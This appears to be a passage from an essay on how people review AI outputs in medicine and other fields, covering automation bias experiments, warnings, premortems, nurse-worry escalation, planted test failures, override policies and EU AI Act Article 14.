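In the best-known test, from 2021, about 200 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misread a quarter of the pictures. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to click for them, wait 30 seconds or choose an answer first. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw everything immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced one of the three obstacles and 49% for those with no AI. The obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost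 to the AI's mistakes.

Across all the meals, workers with and without obstacles did about equally well, at 57% and 56%. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the obstacles also made people follow the AI less when it was right. That trade-off may still be worthwhile in medicine, where a missed failure can be very harmful.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on 373 people's judgements of violence risk in psychiatry, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. Across two tasks, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced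 it more. People can check every step in tasks like these, so leaving some out removes a useful aid. A radiologist can't check a cue that the rationale omits, and may have more to gain from a delay.

The 2021 experiment delayed the AI's suggestion together with its explanation. A tool that shows "no bleed" immediately and its five-step explanation only on request has already framed the case for the clinician. If that framing impairs the clinician's judgement, the hospital needs to delay the verdict as well as the explanation.

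### Warnings on particular cases

A warning can be designed to make reviewers more suspicious only where the AI is likely to be wrong. In a June 2026 trial with 72 physicians, the warning combined the model's accuracy on a benchmark with a colour-coded rating of its advice by three other models. The benchmark figure is the same for every patient, so only the rating can help a physician identify which cases need a closer look. In signal detection terms, the benchmark figure can shift a physician's criterion for all cases, while an accurate rating adds evidence about the current case.

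The wording of the general part also matters. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warnings can reduce the influence of a biased AI, and that stressing its risk of error works better than stressing its accuracy. "Right in 90% of cases" is more reassuring than "wrong in 10% of cases", though both contain the same information.

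When failures are rare, even good ratings will produce mostly false warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 outputs contain 10 failures, and that the other models mark 70% of the failures and 2% of the sound outputs in red. The reviewer sees about 207 red ratings, of which seven are correct. That may be acceptable, because rechecking 207 outputs is far less work than rechecking 10,000.

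The three failures rated green are more worrying. A reviewer sees a green rating as a second vote for the AI's answer, but the warning system and the AI may miss the same failures if they learned from similar data. A warning system could therefore raise the overall catch rate while making experts less likely to act on their own unease about the cases it misses. Detecting this effect requires a separate catch rate for the failures rated green.

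A milder change is to have the AI describe what it found without recommending a response. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups sent the police more often to emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. The study concerns how the AI presents its verdict rather than how it explains it, but a hospital could apply the same idea by having the tool report "no bright area found" instead of "no bleed".

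### Imagining that the answer is wrong

Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem for plans, and a reviewer can adapt it to a single output. For example, before approving "no bleed", a radiologist supposes that the patient turned out to have a bleed and asks where on the scan it would have been.

A premortem, in which the radiologist assumes the AI's answer is wrong and explains why, gives the radiologist an alternative to the AI's framing. If explaining a possibility makes people treat it as true for a while, a premortem should make the opposite answer more believable, just as a rationale does for the AI's answer. Two-sided explanations have a similar aim, but they supply the objections instead of having the radiologist produce them.

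The evidence for premortems on AI output is indirect. The closest procedure tested in controlled trials is Mamede's structured reflection, which has usually improved diagnosis, though not among the students Lambe and colleagues tested. Only naming alternatives did not help the students reading electrocardiograms, so for a premortem to work, reviewers probably have to search the case again.

Premortems also take a lot of time for each failure when failures are rare. If one output in a thousand is a failure and each premortem takes a minute, the reviewer will spend almost 17 hours on premortems for every failure that comes up. An organisation could reserve them for cases where a mistake would do the most harm or that already seem odd. Even then, a premortem favours failures that the reviewer can picture, so it may add little when the reviewer feels uneasy but can't say why.

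### Calling for help on worry alone

Some hospitals already have a procedure for acting on unease without a stated reason. Many hospitals have rapid response teams, intensive care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient seems to be getting worse. A nurse usually calls the team when a measurement such as blood pressure crosses a set limit, but some hospitals also let nurses call just because they are worried. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, quotes a definition of nursing intuition as "a judgment without a rationale".

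This procedure addresses the missing-reason mechanism. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,634 calls over two years at a large private hospital in São Paulo.

| Reason for the call | Calls | Patients moved to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% |
| Nurse's worry only | 1,263 | 40% |
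| Both | 1,797 | 37% |

So worry alone was nearly as good a sign of serious trouble as an abnormal measurement. Calls based on worry alone led to about 505 transfers to intensive care, and about 758 more did not lead to a transfer. The wards admitted about 72,000 patients in those two years, so there was about one call without a transfer for every 95 patients. Many of those calls weren't wasted, since doctors prescribed drugs after about three quarters of all calls based on worry alone.

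Gentil and colleagues suggest that worry may have prevented some transfers by bringing help earlier, but the lower rate could equally mean that the patients were less ill. The study can't distinguish these explanations or show how many of the 505 patients would have crossed a limit an hour later and received help anyway.

*Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* covers only patients whom a rapid response team moved to intensive care or a step-down unit (the level between intensive care and a ward). For 22.2% of these 3,841 patients, the only reason for calling the team was that a member of staff was worried. If the hospital had required an abnormal measurement, staff would have had no grounds to call the team for those patients at that moment.

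England has extended a similar right to families as well as staff. Martha Mills, 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after her hospital failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, anyone worried about a patient can ask for an urgent review, and staff can ask for one from a different team. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), 61% of the 1,781 calls from staff up to February 2026 helped identify acute deterioration. The same figures imply a rate of about 28% for calls from patients and families, which suggests that clinical experience makes worry a much more reliable sign of deterioration.

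By the end of March 2026, the helplines had received 13,481 calls, of which 574 led to a transfer to intensive care or another step up in care, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). Calls that do not concern deterioration often uncover another problem, such as a delayed drug or test. But neither set of figures includes patients who deteriorated without anyone calling, so the catch rate is unknown.

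None of these nurses or families was disputing an AI's answer, and many of them could probably have said what worried them. The arrangement still carries over to AI review. A worried nurse calls someone with more expertise, who examines the patient and decides whether to change the treatment.

### Planted failures

Airport X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether they caught the fake. An organisation could plant failures among AI outputs in the same way. Reviewers would then see failures more often and get feedback on whether they caught them.

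Suppose a reviewer checks 11,000 outputs a year, and 11 of them are real failures. Planting one failure in every hundred outputs would add 110 more. It would also let the organisation measure the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer's true catch rate is 50%, a measurement based on 11 failures could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points in either direction, and one based on 110 failures by about 9.

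Planting has to come with feedback, which Wolfe's baggage searchers received along with their bursts of common targets.

The choice of failures determines what reviewers learn. If the planners write obvious contradictions into the AI's reasons, reviewers will get better at finding contradictions. Exercising expert intuition requires real past failures, including some in which every written step is true. Reviewers must also get credit for flagging a failure without knowing why. They could plausibly learn to recognise an AI's mistakes from feedback alone, as the mushroom sorters learned to recognise species. The organisation would have to replace the set of failures after each major update to the model, and it must withdraw every planted output before anyone acts on it. In a hospital, a planted "no bleed" that reached a patient's record could leave a bleed untreated.

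### The case against unexplained overrides

Letting experts overrule an AI on a feeling can easily make decisions worse. Grove and Meehl's arithmetic still applies, and most of the bail judges failed its test. Where outcomes are hard to predict, restricting overrides will usually make an organisation's decisions more accurate. The problem also arises outside such fields. When the clinicians in the middle ear study rejected the AI's suggestion, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time.

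Unexplained overrides can also hide prejudice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people followed a risk algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. People who do this may sincerely feel that certain cases "look wrong". If the organisation doesn't ask for their reasons, an auditor can't examine the reasoning in any single case and the defendant can't contest it.

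Written reasons are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because people can find respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds. Patterns across many cases are harder to disguise, so an auditor can compare how often a reviewer overrides the AI for different groups of people, and how often those overrides turn out to be right. This only works if the organisation finds out what happened afterwards, but a bail court, for example, never learns whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial.

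These objections are much stronger against overrides than against requests for a second look. A mistaken call to a rapid response team leads to an unnecessary visit to the ward, while a mistaken decision to detain someone takes away their freedom. Escalation is most useful when the second person can gather new evidence, as a doctor can by examining the patient or ordering another scan. If that person can only reread the same file, escalating a hunch that is no better than chance wastes both people's time.

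### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places its demands mainly on the system and the organisation using it. It requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on.

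Awareness alone may not achieve much. Warning doctors about misleading details did not help them, and a legal requirement does not by itself make anyone think more clearly. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A hospital could meet the wording of Article 14 with a training course and an override button, and still show every radiologist the AI's reasons before they read the scan.

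The law comes closer to requiring independent judgement when a system identifies a person remotely, for example from a camera image. At least two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't specify who should judge first or require an overseer to give a reason for an override. The rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, so organisations still have time to test procedures before then.

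### Whether to demand reasons

Even without a legal duty, many organisations will want a written reason for every override. Evidence from nursing suggests that this would stop people from voicing some justified hunches. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which nurses looked for further justification before calling a team about a subtle change, feared a reprimand for calling unnecessarily, and found it hard to convince doctors when their evidence was subjective. In one study in the review, nurses who decided analytically called the team twice as often as those who decided intuitively. The intuitive nurses may have noticed less, but they may also have been less able to justify a call.

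The evidence from Catalonia's prisons is more ambiguous. Officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and a second person must approve any change to its estimate. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. That doesn't prove they should have disagreed more, since a group can be high-risk even if most of its members never reoffend. Needing approval also doesn't always stop people from overriding a system, since the hotline staff overrode mistaken risk scores despite needing it.

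A direct test would let some reviewers flag a case with one click, require others to write a reason, and compare how many failures each group catches and how many false alarms it raises. If requiring a reason only discourages careless flags, false alarms should fall and reviewers should catch as many failures as before. If it suppresses hunches, reviewers should catch fewer failures, with the largest drop among those that leave no visible flaw in the AI's explanation.

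In the meantime, an organisation can let one person flag a case and require another to give the reason for the decision. The radiologist flags the scan and says why if possible, but may answer "can't say". A colleague then reads the scan without seeing the AI's steps and has to write a reason for whatever decision follows. This puts a reason that someone can audit in the patient's file, and lets the first radiologist raise a concern without having to explain it.

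The hospital would still have to watch for radiologists who flag too much, which takes more data than a single year of real cases provides. If one radiologist is right about four flags out of 20 and another about eight, the difference could easily be luck. The hospital would need to plant failures among the cases to distinguish skilled radiologists from overcautious ones.
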